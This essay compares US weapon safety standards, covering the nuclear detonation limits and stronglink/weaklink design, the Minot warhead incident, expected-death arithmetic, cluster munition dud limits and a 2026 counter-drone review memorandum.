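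Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident. Walske wanted the requirement to cover everyday conditions as well, and those involved settled on a limit a thousand times stricter for such conditions. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance for 10,000 weapons falls to one in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably" acceptable. In his account, the participants multiplied the risk by the size of the stockpile and chose a limit that gave a tolerable result, without calculating how much worse a nuclear explosion is than a shell that bursts too early.

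Walske sent the limits to the commission on 14 March 1968, seven weeks after the Thule crash. The crash added urgency, but the discussions had begun the year before. Like the fuze standard, the letter also set a looser limit after launch, allowing missile warheads a one-in-10,000 chance of premature detonation between launch and the final arming signal. According to Stevens, Walske understood from informal discussions that the new standards would not increase the time or cost of developing weapons.

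The Department of Defense now words the three criteria for all US nuclear weapons roughly as follows:

- **Normal environments.** Before the weapon receives the enabling signals and the arming signal, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may be at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- **Abnormal environments.** Before the weapon receives the enabling signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may be at most one in a million per credible accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.
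- **One-point safety.** If the high explosive goes off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT may be at most one in a million.

Normal environments are the conditions the weapon should survive in full working order, such as the shock of a missile launch or a drop of up to two inches in its container. In abnormal environments, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a fire at sea, the weapon must stay safe but need not work afterwards.

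The second limit assumes an accident has happened, so the total risk also depends on how many accidents there are. Ten weapons in accidents, at one in a million each, add up to a risk of one in 100,000, which is as much as the first limit allows for 10,000 weapons over their lives. The crashes at Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule alone involved 13 weapons, so ending the airborne patrols may have reduced the risk as much as better switches did.

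Designers had tested what happened when the explosive went off at its outer surface, but around 1967 they realized that if it went off at one particular point, the chance of a nuclear yield was about one in 1,000. Some argued that an accident had perhaps one chance in 1,000 of setting it off at exactly that point, and multiplied the two figures to get one in a million. Stevens considers this a basic weakness of such calculations, because the uncertainty in each figure carries over into the product. The third criterion, as worded in 1968, requires the chance of a nuclear yield to be no more than one in a million when the explosive is detonated at any one point, so designers can no longer factor in how unlikely an accident is to set it off there.

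### Why Sandia stopped calculating every failure

A fault tree for an accident would have to include every way that fire, impact and stray current could connect the wrong wires. Stevens's department tried this on the wiring of a hypothetical electric stove, which it considered a fair stand-in for an early weapon. The computer code produced far more possible failure paths than anyone could analyse.

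Tests on real parts gave worse results. When burned, the plastic around circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity, creating new connections between circuits. Engineers had assumed that a fire would break connections and disable the weapon. Weaver adds that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact could force switches closed. Sandia kept a room of burned circuit boards to show visiting officials. In a similar test on a new warhead for the Walleye bomb, a high current damaged a board, and the laboratory's managers had production stopped and the few finished units recalled for a fix.

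Stevens therefore wanted a method that did not depend on probabilities. His department changed the question from how a weapon would behave in a fire to whether it would behave as its designers had predicted. It aimed for a few parts with simple, well-understood behaviour, so that sceptics could examine each part and challenge the prediction. Stevens led this work, so his account is not neutral, but it also records his laboratory's mistakes.

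### The four principles

The resulting design, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, follows four principles.

**Isolation** means enclosing the parts that can start a detonation in a metal barrier that blocks lightning, power surges and other electrical energy. The space inside is the exclusion region. Real firing signals enter through a stronglink, a rugged switch that must stay locked through severe heat, impact and high voltage.

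**Incompatibility** means that nothing in an accident should resemble the signal that opens a stronglink. Designers avoid ordinary forms of power, such as the 440-volt supply common in industry. Each stronglink opens only to its own pattern of long and short pulses, and locks in the safe position if it receives any other. The pattern for the first stronglink shows human intent, and the weapon must not store it, so a person has to enter it. The pattern for the second usually comes from a device that checks whether the weapon is on its expected flight path.

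**Inoperability** means that the weapon must stop working before its barrier fails. At least one part it needs to detonate is a weaklink, designed to fail at a much lower level of heat or damage than the barrier and stronglinks. Wolfgang compares this to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must give way long before the steel head does.

If the safeguards are independent, engineers can multiply their failure rates, as they do for the two locks of a fuze. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says that a weapon needs at least three safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. If each fails once in 1,000 times, the chance of two failing together is one in a million, and the chance of three failing together is one in a billion.

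### A weapon in a fire

Suppose that a truck carrying a warhead crashes, brings down a power line and catches fire. The table follows the warhead through the accident, using Wolfgang's simplified example, which does not describe a real design:

| Stage | Ordinary safety switch | Two stronglinks | Weaklink | What prevents a detonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal transport | Works | Locked | Intact | Three safeguards, together one in a billion |
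| Crash, with the power line touching the warhead | Assumed destroyed | Locked | Intact | Two stronglinks, together one in a million |
| Fire heats the warhead | Assumed destroyed | Locked | Fails | The weapon can no longer work, and the stronglinks still hold |
| Fire continues | Assumed destroyed | May fail | Already failed | The weapon can no longer work |

The stronglinks have to keep current out of the exclusion region until the weaklink fails, because until then the weapon could still work if current entered in the right form. After that, the stronglinks can fail safely. Engineers call this the thermal race, and the weaklink has to fail first.

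In the last stage, multiplying 1,000 by 1,000 is no longer valid, because nobody can say how often a half-melted stronglink fails. Wolfgang bases the whole one-in-a-million claim on the weaklink, so the claim depends on the order in which the parts fail.

### Physics and judgment

The weaklink argument is strong because melting points vary little. Suppose a weaklink fails at about 250 °C and the stronglinks at about 600 °C, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 50 °C. If both parts heat up together, the stronglinks would fail first only if the gap were seven standard deviations smaller than expected, which has a probability of about one in a trillion on a normal distribution. But if a jet of flame heats the stronglinks 300 °C more than the weaklink, the margin shrinks to one standard deviation, and the chance that the stronglinks fail first rises to about one in six. Designers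 therefore try to put the two parts next to each other. Physics determines the melting points, but whether every credible fire will heat both parts evenly is a matter of judgment.

A good physical argument also supports the coded signals. If a pattern had 24 pulses, each long or short, a random sequence would match it about once in 17 million tries. Electrical noise in a wreck is not random in this way, so analysts compare the patterns with naturally occurring signals. The second stronglink is harder to judge because its pattern is often stored in the weapon's flight-sensing device, and designers have to show that a damaged device will not send it.

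The estimate of one failure in 1,000 for each stronglink is hard to confirm for accidents. Engineers could check it by repeated trials in normal conditions, but every accident trial destroys the part, and there are too many combinations of crash, fire and current to try. Donnell writes that no number of destructive tests would be enough, given the uncertainty about possible accidents, and that safety has to be built in from the start. Engineers therefore use computer models, check them against a limited number of tests, and judge that the results hold for accidents they haven't tested.

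The independence of the two stronglinks is also a judgment. As with fuze locks, even a rare shared fault would put the pair well over the limit. Using different patterns protects against one wrong signal opening both stronglinks, but not against a bad batch of metal used in both. Weaver accepts that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

He also writes that a properly designed weapon meets the limits in any kind of accident. His own description does not fully support this, because he says that a typical weapon has at least a weaklink for heat, while weaklinks for impact and crushing are only "encouraged". A warhead with only a heat weaklink depends on its barrier and stronglinks in an accident that crushes it without heating it. The Department of Defense states flatly that any force strong enough to get past the stronglink would rupture the weaklink, but this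 has to be shown for each design.

The one-point criterion covers only an explosion that starts in one place. Donnell said in 2011 that no design requirement covered accidents that set off the explosive at several points, though engineers have to evaluate the danger. Kidder warned Congress in 1991, in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, that nearly simultaneous detonations at or near the detonators would surely cause a large nuclear explosion. He thought only a mechanical device that keeps the weapon from working until someone arms it could fully protect against this.

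The safety claim still has substance despite these weaknesses. A weapon that stays safe because a part has melted is much easier to trust than one that depends on a 28-volt switch. But one in a billion, like the limit for fuzes, is mainly a design rule, and here it requires three strong, separate safeguards. In about 1970, Stevens and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed not to assign probabilities in nuclear safety analyses, and Stevens says this position continued. The weapons still had to meet numerical limits.

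### Four standards and two departments

A safe warhead could still end up in the wrong hands or on the wrong aircraft. The Department of Defense therefore also reviews each nuclear weapon system, which includes the aircraft or missile, the crew and the procedures, against four surety standards in Directive 3150.02. They require positive measures, meaning features or procedures that exist specifically to stop the event, in order to:

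1. keep weapons that are in accidents, or that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders;
3. prevent inadvertent arming, launching or release in normal and credible abnormal environments; and
4. keep weapons adequately secure.

None of the four has a number, because they cover theft, sabotage and disobedience, and nobody can estimate the probability of those the way an engineer estimates the failure rate of a switch.

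Two departments share the judgment. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration designs and builds the warheads, and the Department of Defense has custody of them for most of their lives. A 1983 agreement commits both to protecting public health and safety. The Department of Energy has similar standards of its own, one of which, Donnell notes, also aims to prevent the high explosive from detonating or burning, which could scatter plutonium.

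Having two departments involved has changed some weapons. Stevens reprints a 1970s paper he co-wrote with a Livermore physicist about the groups that studied the safety of each weapon system. The military chaired these groups, and the energy agency had a vote. Some of the agency's minority opinions led to major changes, including extra protection for the launch circuits of Polaris and Poseidon submarine missiles. Designers must prove that a weapon is safe, and Donnell says reviewers inside and outside the laboratory challenge them aggressively. He admits that some parts of every design fall short of the ideal.

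This gives the departments more independence than a program manager who accepts risks on his own weapon, but both still need the weapon. People inside the laboratories could also find it hard to object. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, wrote a memo, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out how many more people worked on reliability than on safety. Managers withdrew it and kept one copy on file. Stevens thinks its tone was accusatory and would have helped the laboratory's critics. But the memo started a debate, and Brumleve took part in the review that shaped Sandia's safety work for decades.

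### People, codes and guards

Anyone who works on nuclear weapons or has access to them without an escort must first pass a reliability program. Both departments check a candidate's security background, health, personnel record and professional qualifications, and interview the candidate. An official then decides whether to certify the person and must reconsider if doubts arise later.

The two-person rule prohibits even certified people from being alone with a weapon. At least two must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized action. The rule follows the same reasoning as using two stronglinks, and it can fail in the same way if both people share a mistaken belief.

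Use control prevents deliberate unauthorized use while allowing authorized use. A permissive action link blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and strategic bombers need a code from outside before they can launch or release their weapons. Some weapons have a system that lets a person disable them without an explosion, and some destroy their own critical parts if anyone tampers with them. Not every weapon has all of these features.

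The security rules require guards to deny unauthorized access and, if they fail, to regain control of the weapon immediately. The two departments test this through inspections, computer simulations and exercises in which one force tries to get past the guards.

### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The aircraft stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next day. It was parked there for hours before airmen noticed the warheads. For about a day and a half, nobody responsible for the weapons knew where they were.

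The Air Force's investigation found that crews had skipped required checks at several stages. The people who took the missiles out of storage, those who moved them and the aircrew were each supposed to verify what the missiles carried. The aircrew checked only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads.

The warheads' built-in safeguards were still in place, so the flight did not show that a detonation was likely. But a crash could have spread plutonium, and the emergency crews would not have known that nuclear weapons were aboard. The incident was a common-cause failure of people, in which one mistaken belief defeated several checks. Once everyone believed that the missiles carried dummy warheads, the special rules for nuclear weapons did not seem to apply.

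### Warheads with fewer safety features

All US warheads must meet the same criteria, but two important safety features are missing from some of them.

Insensitive high explosive is heavier and bulkier than conventional high explosive, so some warheads could not use it and still meet their military requirements. A fire-resistant pit has a metal shell designed to hold molten plutonium during a fuel fire.

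Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, graded the stockpile by these features in 1991. His "enhanced electrical isolation" is the exclusion region design described above:

| Grade | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Electrical isolation, insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pit | W87 missile warhead, B83 bomb |
| B | Electrical isolation and insensitive explosive | Newer B61 bombs, W80 cruise missile warheads |
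| C | Electrical isolation only | W76 and W88 submarine missile warheads, W78 land-based missile warhead |
| D | None of these | Older weapons, many of them due for retirement |

The W88 had entered the stockpile in 1990, four years after the better-protected W87, so age alone did not explain the lower grades. Trident submarine missiles carried up to eight warheads around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, and the warheads themselves used the more sensitive type of explosive. After an expert panel raised the problem, the Navy began attaching the warheads only after loading the missile into the submarine. This reduced the chance of a dangerous accident without changing the warhead.

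Kidder suggested a similar solution for bombs and cruise missiles. Since 84 percent of the accidents he listed involved aircraft, he proposed banning the air transport of nuclear weapons in peacetime and keeping armed bombers away from active runways. A fire-resistant pit does not help if the high explosive detonates, which typically contaminates an area about 100 times larger than a fire does. The pit could also melt in burning rocket fuel, which can reach about 2,000 °C, twice the temperature of an aircraft fuel fire.

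These features mainly concern plutonium, and the three numerical criteria do not limit how often an accident may scatter it. The detonations at Palomares scattered plutonium without a nuclear yield, so a weapon that meets all three limits could still cause a similar accident. Stevens set up a group to find a probability of plutonium release that the public would accept. It concluded that the limit would have to be too strict for any weapon designer to work within.

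From 1968 to 1970, Sandia also tried to design a bomb that would survive almost any accident without its explosive detonating. It found that the bomb would have to be several inches wider, and so heavier, which the Air Force was unlikely to want. Weaver writes that the later B61-12 bomb program included new stronglinks and weaklinks, but that officials put off larger safety improvements because they would have taken too much money and time.

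The basic electrical design also spread slowly. The 1968 limits applied only to new and refurbished weapons, so older weapons stayed in service. According to Weaver, only half of the stockpile had the enhanced electrical design as late as 1990. He adds that participants in a 2012 workshop of two scientific organizations were not greatly worried about the safety of the warheads of the time, and worried more about cyber security and control over the weapons' use.

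### The five questions

1. **Which event must not happen?** A nuclear weapon must not produce a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT unless the president has ordered its use. The surety standards also cover theft and unauthorized launch.

2. **What limit applies?** The limits are one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, one in a million per credible accident, and one in a million if the high explosive goes off at one point. Plutonium release has no numerical limit.

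3. **What evidence counts, and who has to produce it?** The weapon's designers have to show that separate safeguards will fail safely and in a predictable order. They use material properties, component tests and computer models, because they cannot test the full claim.

4. **Who approves?** The Departments of Defense and Energy share the judgment, and groups from both study each weapon system, including its crew and procedures.

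5. **How are exceptions made?** The Department of Defense reports no exceptions to the numerical criteria today. Designers can leave out insensitive explosive or a fire-resistant pit for reasons of weight, size, performance or cost, and after 1968 older weapons stayed in service for decades without the newer design.

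## Why the bars differ: consequence, volume, cost and politics

The four regimes differ on all five questions:

| | Fuzes | Insensitive munitions | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which event must not happen? | Arming or functioning before safe separation | A violent reaction to fire, bullets, fragments, a shaped charge jet or a neighbouring detonation | An attack that the commander or operator did not intend | A nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT without the president's order; theft; unauthorized launch |
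| What limit applies? | One in a million per fuze before arming begins, looser after that | Burning in four tests, explosion in two | No number; failures at "acceptable levels" | One in a billion per weapon lifetime; one in a million per accident |
| What evidence counts? | Fault trees, analysis of components, tests with one lock defeated | Tests on a few whole munitions | Realistic tests without a pass mark, legal review, trained operators | Material properties, component tests, computer models |
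| Who approves? | Specialist boards outside the program | Service boards, then a committee of senior officers if a munition fails | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, twice | The Departments of Defense and Energy |
| How are exceptions made? | A senior official accepts the risk or proceeds without a certificate | Two-year plans covering many munitions | Four exempt categories; a waiver for urgent need | None reported for the numbers, but older designs stayed in service |

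One natural explanation is that limits are stricter where a failure would kill more people, or where more weapons could fail. Two of the regimes state their limit as a probability, so simple arithmetic can test this explanation for those two.

### Expected deaths at the limit

The expected number of deaths is the number of weapons (*N*), times the chance that each one fails (*p*), times the deaths that one failure causes (*d*):

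expected deaths = *N* × *p* × *d*

A million fuzes is ten months' supply at the Army's goal of 100,000 155 mm artillery shells a month. If each fuze just met the limit of a one-in-a-million chance of going off before launch, on average one would do so. If it killed three people, as many as died at Camp Doha, the expected toll would be three deaths.

The US stockpile holds about 3,700 nuclear warheads. If each just met the one-in-a-billion limit, and a detonation near a city killed 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 3,700 × 0.000000001 × 100,000, or about 0.4.

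The numbers of deaths are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them:

| Weapons | Limit per weapon | Assumed deaths per event | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 fuzes | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 fuzes | 1 in a million | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 fuzes | 1 in a million | 100 | 100 |
| 3,700 warheads | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| 3,700 warheads | 1 in a billion | 100,000 | 0.4 |
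| 3,700 warheads | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 3.7 |

With the middle values, the two tolls would match if the nuclear limit were about one in 120 million. The actual limit is eight times stricter. If warheads only had to meet the fuze limit, the expected toll would be 370. Consequence therefore justifies a nuclear limit at least a hundred times stricter than the one for fuzes, but it does not explain the full factor of one thousand.

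Volume raises the expected deaths from fuzes, because the Army uses them up and replaces them, while a warhead can stay in the stockpile for decades. Thirty years of production at 100,000 a month comes to 36 million fuzes and 108 expected deaths, against the same 0.4 for the warheads. A standard meant to limit total deaths would tighten the limit per fuze as production grew. The fuze standard has kept the same figures regardless of how many the Army bought, whereas Carl Walske multiplied the risk by the size of the stockpile before he settled the nuclear limit.

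The fuze limit and the nuclear accident limit are both one in a million, but the fuze limit covers a fuze's whole life before arming, most of which is uneventful. The nuclear accident limit applies only once a crash, fire or lightning strike has happened. Comparing the two requires multiplying the nuclear figure by the chance that a warhead has such an accident. If one warhead in 1,000 had one during its life, the risk from accidents would be one in a billion per warhead, the same as the limit for normal conditions.

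In a stockpile of 3,700, one in 1,000 is about four warheads. If more than that are in accidents, accidents contribute more to the total than everything else. Even if the 13 weapons in the crashes at Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule had met today's accident limit, they would have added 13 × 0.000001 × 100,000, or 1.3 expected deaths.

### What the sum leaves out

The limits are ceilings, and nobody has measured the true rates. A typical fuze may be much safer than its limit, or less safe if a shared fault has gone unnoticed. Accident records do not help much, because the worst conventional accidents often had causes other than the fuze. Hayles lists twelve major accidents with American munitions between 1926 and 1991, which killed 597 people, 320 of them at the Port Chicago naval magazine in California in 1944. The Camp Doha accident started with a heater, and the *Forrestal* accident with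 a rocket motor. Insensitive munitions are meant to make such accidents less deadly, but the regime that governs them sets no probability that could be included in the calculation.

The sum also counts 100,000 deaths in one place the same as 100,000 deaths in separate accidents. A destroyed city loses its hospitals, its government and whole families at once, and contamination may keep survivors from returning. People also dread some hazards, such as radiation, more than their death tolls would suggest. Some economists would ignore dread and spend money wherever it saves the most lives. Others reply that fear is a harm, and that voters may reasonably pay to reduce it.

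Escalation could matter more than either. An accidental nuclear explosion might look like an attack, and leaders might have only minutes to decide what it was. If there were a one-in-100 chance of it starting a war that killed 100 million people, each detonation would add a million expected deaths, ten times the direct toll. Total expected deaths for 3,700 warheads would rise from 0.4 to about 4, slightly more than the figure for a million fuzes. Nobody knows whether one in 100 is right, so we cannot tell from this arithmetic whether the nuclear limit is too strict or too loose, but anyone who thinks it is too strict has to believe that escalation is unlikely.

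### Crowded decks and open airfields

Consequences also depend on where a weapon is. The Navy and the Air Force buy many similar bombs and missiles under the same law, but they treated insensitive munitions differently. On an aircraft carrier, weapons, fuel and sailors are always close together, and the Navy made its policy after the carrier fires. According to Hayles, the Air Force concentrated on hazard classification, which determines how far apart munitions must be stored. It added insensitive munitions requirements only to programs it ran jointly with the Navy.

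The Air Force researched less sensitive explosives during the Cold War, when storage space at its overseas bases was short. It stopped when the Cold War ended and the shortage eased.

Keeping munitions at a distance protects people only where there is enough space. Hayles describes a hypothetical but realistic overseas airfield with 42 aircraft parked close together, which would need more than 100 waivers of the distance rules to operate. One accident with ordinary munitions could damage or destroy all 42 aircraft. With munitions as mild as the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, he expects an accident to damage or destroy at most two F-117s, or four of the other fighters.

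The Air Force's approach made sense on a spacious base at home, but less sense on a crowded one abroad. In both services, an accident would mostly have harmed the service's own people and aircraft. A service therefore has a reason to prevent such accidents even without outside oversight.

### What safety costs

Safety can add little to the price of a weapon. The new explosive in the M795 artillery shell added about $48, or 1.6 percent if a shell costs $3,000. The earlier fillings, at $200 or more, would have added nearly 7 percent. Safety accounted for under 5 percent of the standoff missile's development cost, and the missile still came in at less than $300,000 against a ceiling of $400,000, according to Hayles.

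Warhead designers pay for safety mainly in weight, size and performance, as with the wider bomb that Sandia considered. These costs are hard to convert into dollars, but an invented example shows the scale of the problem:

| | Third lock for a fuze | New safety feature for a warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost per weapon | $10 | $1 million |
| Number of weapons | 1,000,000 | 3,700 |
| Total cost | $10 million | $3.7 billion |
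| Expected deaths prevented, if the feature removed all the risk | 3 | 0.37 |
| Cost per death prevented | $3.3 million | $10 billion |

American transport regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By that measure the fuze lock would be well worth its cost, but the warhead feature would not be unless escalation or dread counts for a great deal. A government that minimized cost per life saved would therefore tighten the fuze limit first. The United States has put its strictest limit on the weapon for which further safety probably costs the most, so cost alone cannot explain the order of the limits.

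Cost has more influence on how quickly a rule reaches existing weapons. Both the 1968 nuclear limits and the insensitive munitions policy made allowances for older weapons, which are expensive to improve. Officials kept the written requirements strict and let the old stock leave service as it aged.

The number of copies of each design matters too. A $500,000 safety review would add 50 cents to the cost of each of a million identical fuzes, but $500 to each of 1,000 drones, and the drone maker may have to pay again after changing the design. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to treat small drones as consumables. One of the orders, quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape*, stated that they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". Small drones are like munitions in price and in the way soldiers use them up, but a drone design may not last long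 enough to repay the cost of a thorough review, while a fuze design can stay the same for years.

### The cluster munition limit

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode, and these duds can kill people who find them years later. American policy on duds is the clearest case of a limit that rose and fell with political attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) gives the fullest account.

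The harm from unexploded submunitions was well known. The International Committee of the Red Cross estimates that 9 million to 27 million remained in Laos after the wars in Southeast Asia, and that they have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties. In the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, American and British forces used almost 13,000 cluster munitions containing about 2 million submunitions. In 2006 Israel left almost a million unexploded submunitions in Lebanon and drew wide international criticism.

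Norway and other governments then negotiated a ban outside the usual arms control forum, without the United States, and agreed on a text on 30 May 2008. On 19 June, the Pentagon issued its own policy. It called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility", but required that any used after 2018 leave less than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Nobody could waive this limit. Through 2018, using munitions that exceeded it required approval from a combatant commander, a senior officer in charge of operations in a region.

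Congress has set a similar legal limit on exports since the 2010 appropriations act. The United States may transfer cluster munitions only if no more than 1 percent become duds "across the range of intended operational environments". The buyer must also agree to use them only against clear military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present.

The limit was hard to meet. Manufacturers claimed dud rates of 2 to 5 percent, while people who clear unexploded ordnance often reported 10 to 30 percent. Mud, trees, age and damage in flight all cause duds. In 2008 the Army stopped buying one rocket warhead because up to 5 percent of its submunitions failed. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, the Pentagon claimed that the Air Force's CBU-105 was the only cluster munition that met the standard. Its manufacturer announced in 2016 that it was ending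 production.

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. In extreme situations, commanders could now use munitions that missed the standard, and the services would keep the old stock, with no deadline, until they had enough replacements. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds. In his memorandum, Shanahan blamed years of underspending on replacements and increasingly strong adversaries. He and the admiral commanding forces in the Pacific also cited a possible war with North Korea.

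In July 2023 the Biden administration began sending Ukraine 155 mm cluster shells from American stocks, saying that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and that allied factories could not make enough. *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine* (Miller, Copp and Baldor, 2023) reports that more than two-thirds of NATO's members had banned the weapon. The legal limit on transfers remained in force, but in its justifications to Congress the administration cited a section of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president provide aid despite such restrictions. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described the shipments as a stopgap that might last months, but the administration was still announcing new transfers in September 2024.

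The United States has since started buying the weapon again. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* describes a contract of 30 September 2025, worth up to $829.1 million, with an Israeli state-owned company for a new 155 mm cluster shell, the XM1208. The press reported it only in February 2026. In December 2025 the Army looked for American factories that could make 30,000 of the shells a year. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigns against the weapon, connects the purchase with Hegseth's December 2025 decision to loosen restrictions on antipersonnel landmines. It also notes that the January 2026 defence strategy no longer mentions civilian harm mitigation.

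### Why civilians abroad counted for less

The expected-loss sum can compare the two groups whom the same shell endangers. Suppose the Army fires 100,000 cluster shells with 80 submunitions each, 8 million in all. In Laos there has been about one civilian casualty for every 900 to 2,700 unexploded submunitions:

| Who is at risk | Failure rate | Failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews and handlers, before launch | 1 in a million shells | 0.1 | 0.3 deaths, at 3 per event |
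| Civilians, if the 1 percent limit holds | 1 in 100 submunitions | 80,000 | About 30 to 90 killed or injured |
| Civilians, at a manufacturer's high estimate | 5 in 100 submunitions | 400,000 | About 150 to 440 killed or injured |

Laos is a rough guide, because people there have lived with the duds for half a century, and other countries may clear theirs sooner. But even the limit the Pentagon dropped would have allowed a hundred times more harm to civilians than the fuze limit allows to crews.

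Part of the gap has technical causes. A fuze in storage can rely on locks that stay shut, while a submunition has to work after landing in mud, and engineers can't make that happen 999,999 times in a million. American officials have also argued that the alternatives are worse, because without cluster munitions armies would fire many more ordinary shells and rockets and destroy more infrastructure. The 2017 memorandum claims that cluster munitions can cause less collateral damage than other weapons. This argument is plausible for attacks on troops in open country but weaker for farmland and villages to which people will return, because it is based on damage on the day of the attack and tends to leave out the duds.

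Ukraine's government asked for the shells, to use on its own territory against an invader that was already using cluster munitions. It could judge better than Washington how to weigh a Ukrainian farmer's risk from duds against the danger of losing more land. That argument doesn't apply to Laos or Iraq, whose civilians had no such say.

The approval process explains much of the remaining difference. Under the Pentagon's general safety standard, a representative of the weapon's users must agree before an official accepts a serious risk, but nobody represents the people who will later live on the battlefield. Pressure to consider them came through treaties, allies, campaign groups and Congress, and it is strongest after a notorious war. The 2018 deadline came ten years after the treaty and fifteen after the invasion of Iraq. By then, the officials who had to carry out the policy had more urgent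 concerns.

Rigidity may also have hurt the cluster munitions policy. It allowed no exceptions after 2018, so once the Pentagon lacked compliant weapons, it had to give up either the weapon or the rule. The insensitive munitions policy has survived for four decades partly because it has always allowed exceptions. The 1 percent law on transfers has lasted longer than the cluster policy, and it allows exceptions if the president justifies them to Congress.

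Cluster munitions still draw public attention. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that they killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest totals on record, and that 87 percent of those whose status is known were civilians. The treaty has 124 members. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) mentions allegations that Israel, the United States or both used the weapons in Iran in 2026. The researchers who compile the casualty figures could not verify these allegations.

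### Delay as a risk

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the use of weapons and sensors against drones, which have increasingly flown over American bases without permission. Officials who review requests must now treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. ExecutiveGov gives the fullest list of the terms:

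- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Where tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the full paperwork continues.
- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the task force that leads the department's work against drones.
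- Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- If an approver has not answered within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office.

The memorandum does not authorize violations of law or compromises to the safety of the public or service members, according to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Under a corrected copy dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The other changes Vincent reports concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

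None of the four regimes counts the people who die because a weapon arrives late, though the memorandum does mention such deaths. An example with invented numbers shows when they should outweigh the benefit of a review. Suppose a base has a one-in-100 chance each month of a drone attack that would kill five people, and a new system would stop half of such attacks. Each month of delay then adds 0.025 expected deaths, so a three-month review adds 0.075. If the review has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill one person, it prevents 0.1 expected deaths, and the base should wait. If another service has already reviewed the same system, and a second review has only a one-in-100 chance of finding another such fault, it prevents 0.01, and the base should not wait.

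On these numbers, Hegseth is right to bar repeat reviews but would be wrong to skip the first one. But deciding what counts as "the same use" takes judgment. A device that shoots down drones over a desert range poses different dangers beside a city airport, where debris and stray shots can hit passengers and neighbours.

Relying on a single review also creates a common-cause failure. If the first service's reviewers miss a fault, every service that adopts their conclusion misses it too. As with two locks on a fuze, the value of a second review depends on how differently its reviewers work, so a second board reading the same test report with the same checklist adds little. The memorandum has the task force keep technical data and hazard assessments for all counter-drone safety reviews, which could help by giving later users one place to report problems.

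The memorandum also changes officials' incentives. The general safety standard already requires approvers to sign for the risks they accept, so requiring a signature on a refusal is fair in principle. But every refusal now goes to the task force for scrutiny, while a bad approval draws attention only if something goes wrong. Interim approvals have a similar weakness, because the reported terms do not define "manageable" and a conditional approval without an end date can stay in force for years after the urgency has passed.

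Hegseth has defended the general policy by arguing that war changes faster than the processes that support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same article gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This supports his claim that defences against drones are urgent, but it does not show that safety reviews, rather than radio licences or a shortage of money, are the main cause of delay. Weapon safety is one of four obstacles the memorandum names.

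### Whether anyone can get the evidence

None of these factors explains why autonomous weapons have no number. A targeting error can kill a busload of people, and thousands of copies can make the same error. Political attention isn't lacking either, since about 30 countries have called for a ban. A better explanation is that a limit is useful only if somebody can show that a weapon meets it, and the evidence is much harder to get for some claims than for others:

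| Claim | How engineers can support it | Scale of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A shell burns mildly in a fire | Burn some shells | 34 shells in the test plan for all six M795 tests |
| Under 1 percent of submunitions are duds | Fire them and count | About 300 without a dud, in each kind of terrain |
| A fuze arms early less than once in a million | Test two locks separately and multiply | About 3,000 clean trials per lock |
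| A warhead in a crash will not detonate | Show that a weaklink melts before the stronglinks fail | Physics, models and a limited number of destructive tests |
| A drone will not mistake civilian vehicles for tanks | Show it realistic vehicles | About 2 million clean encounters |

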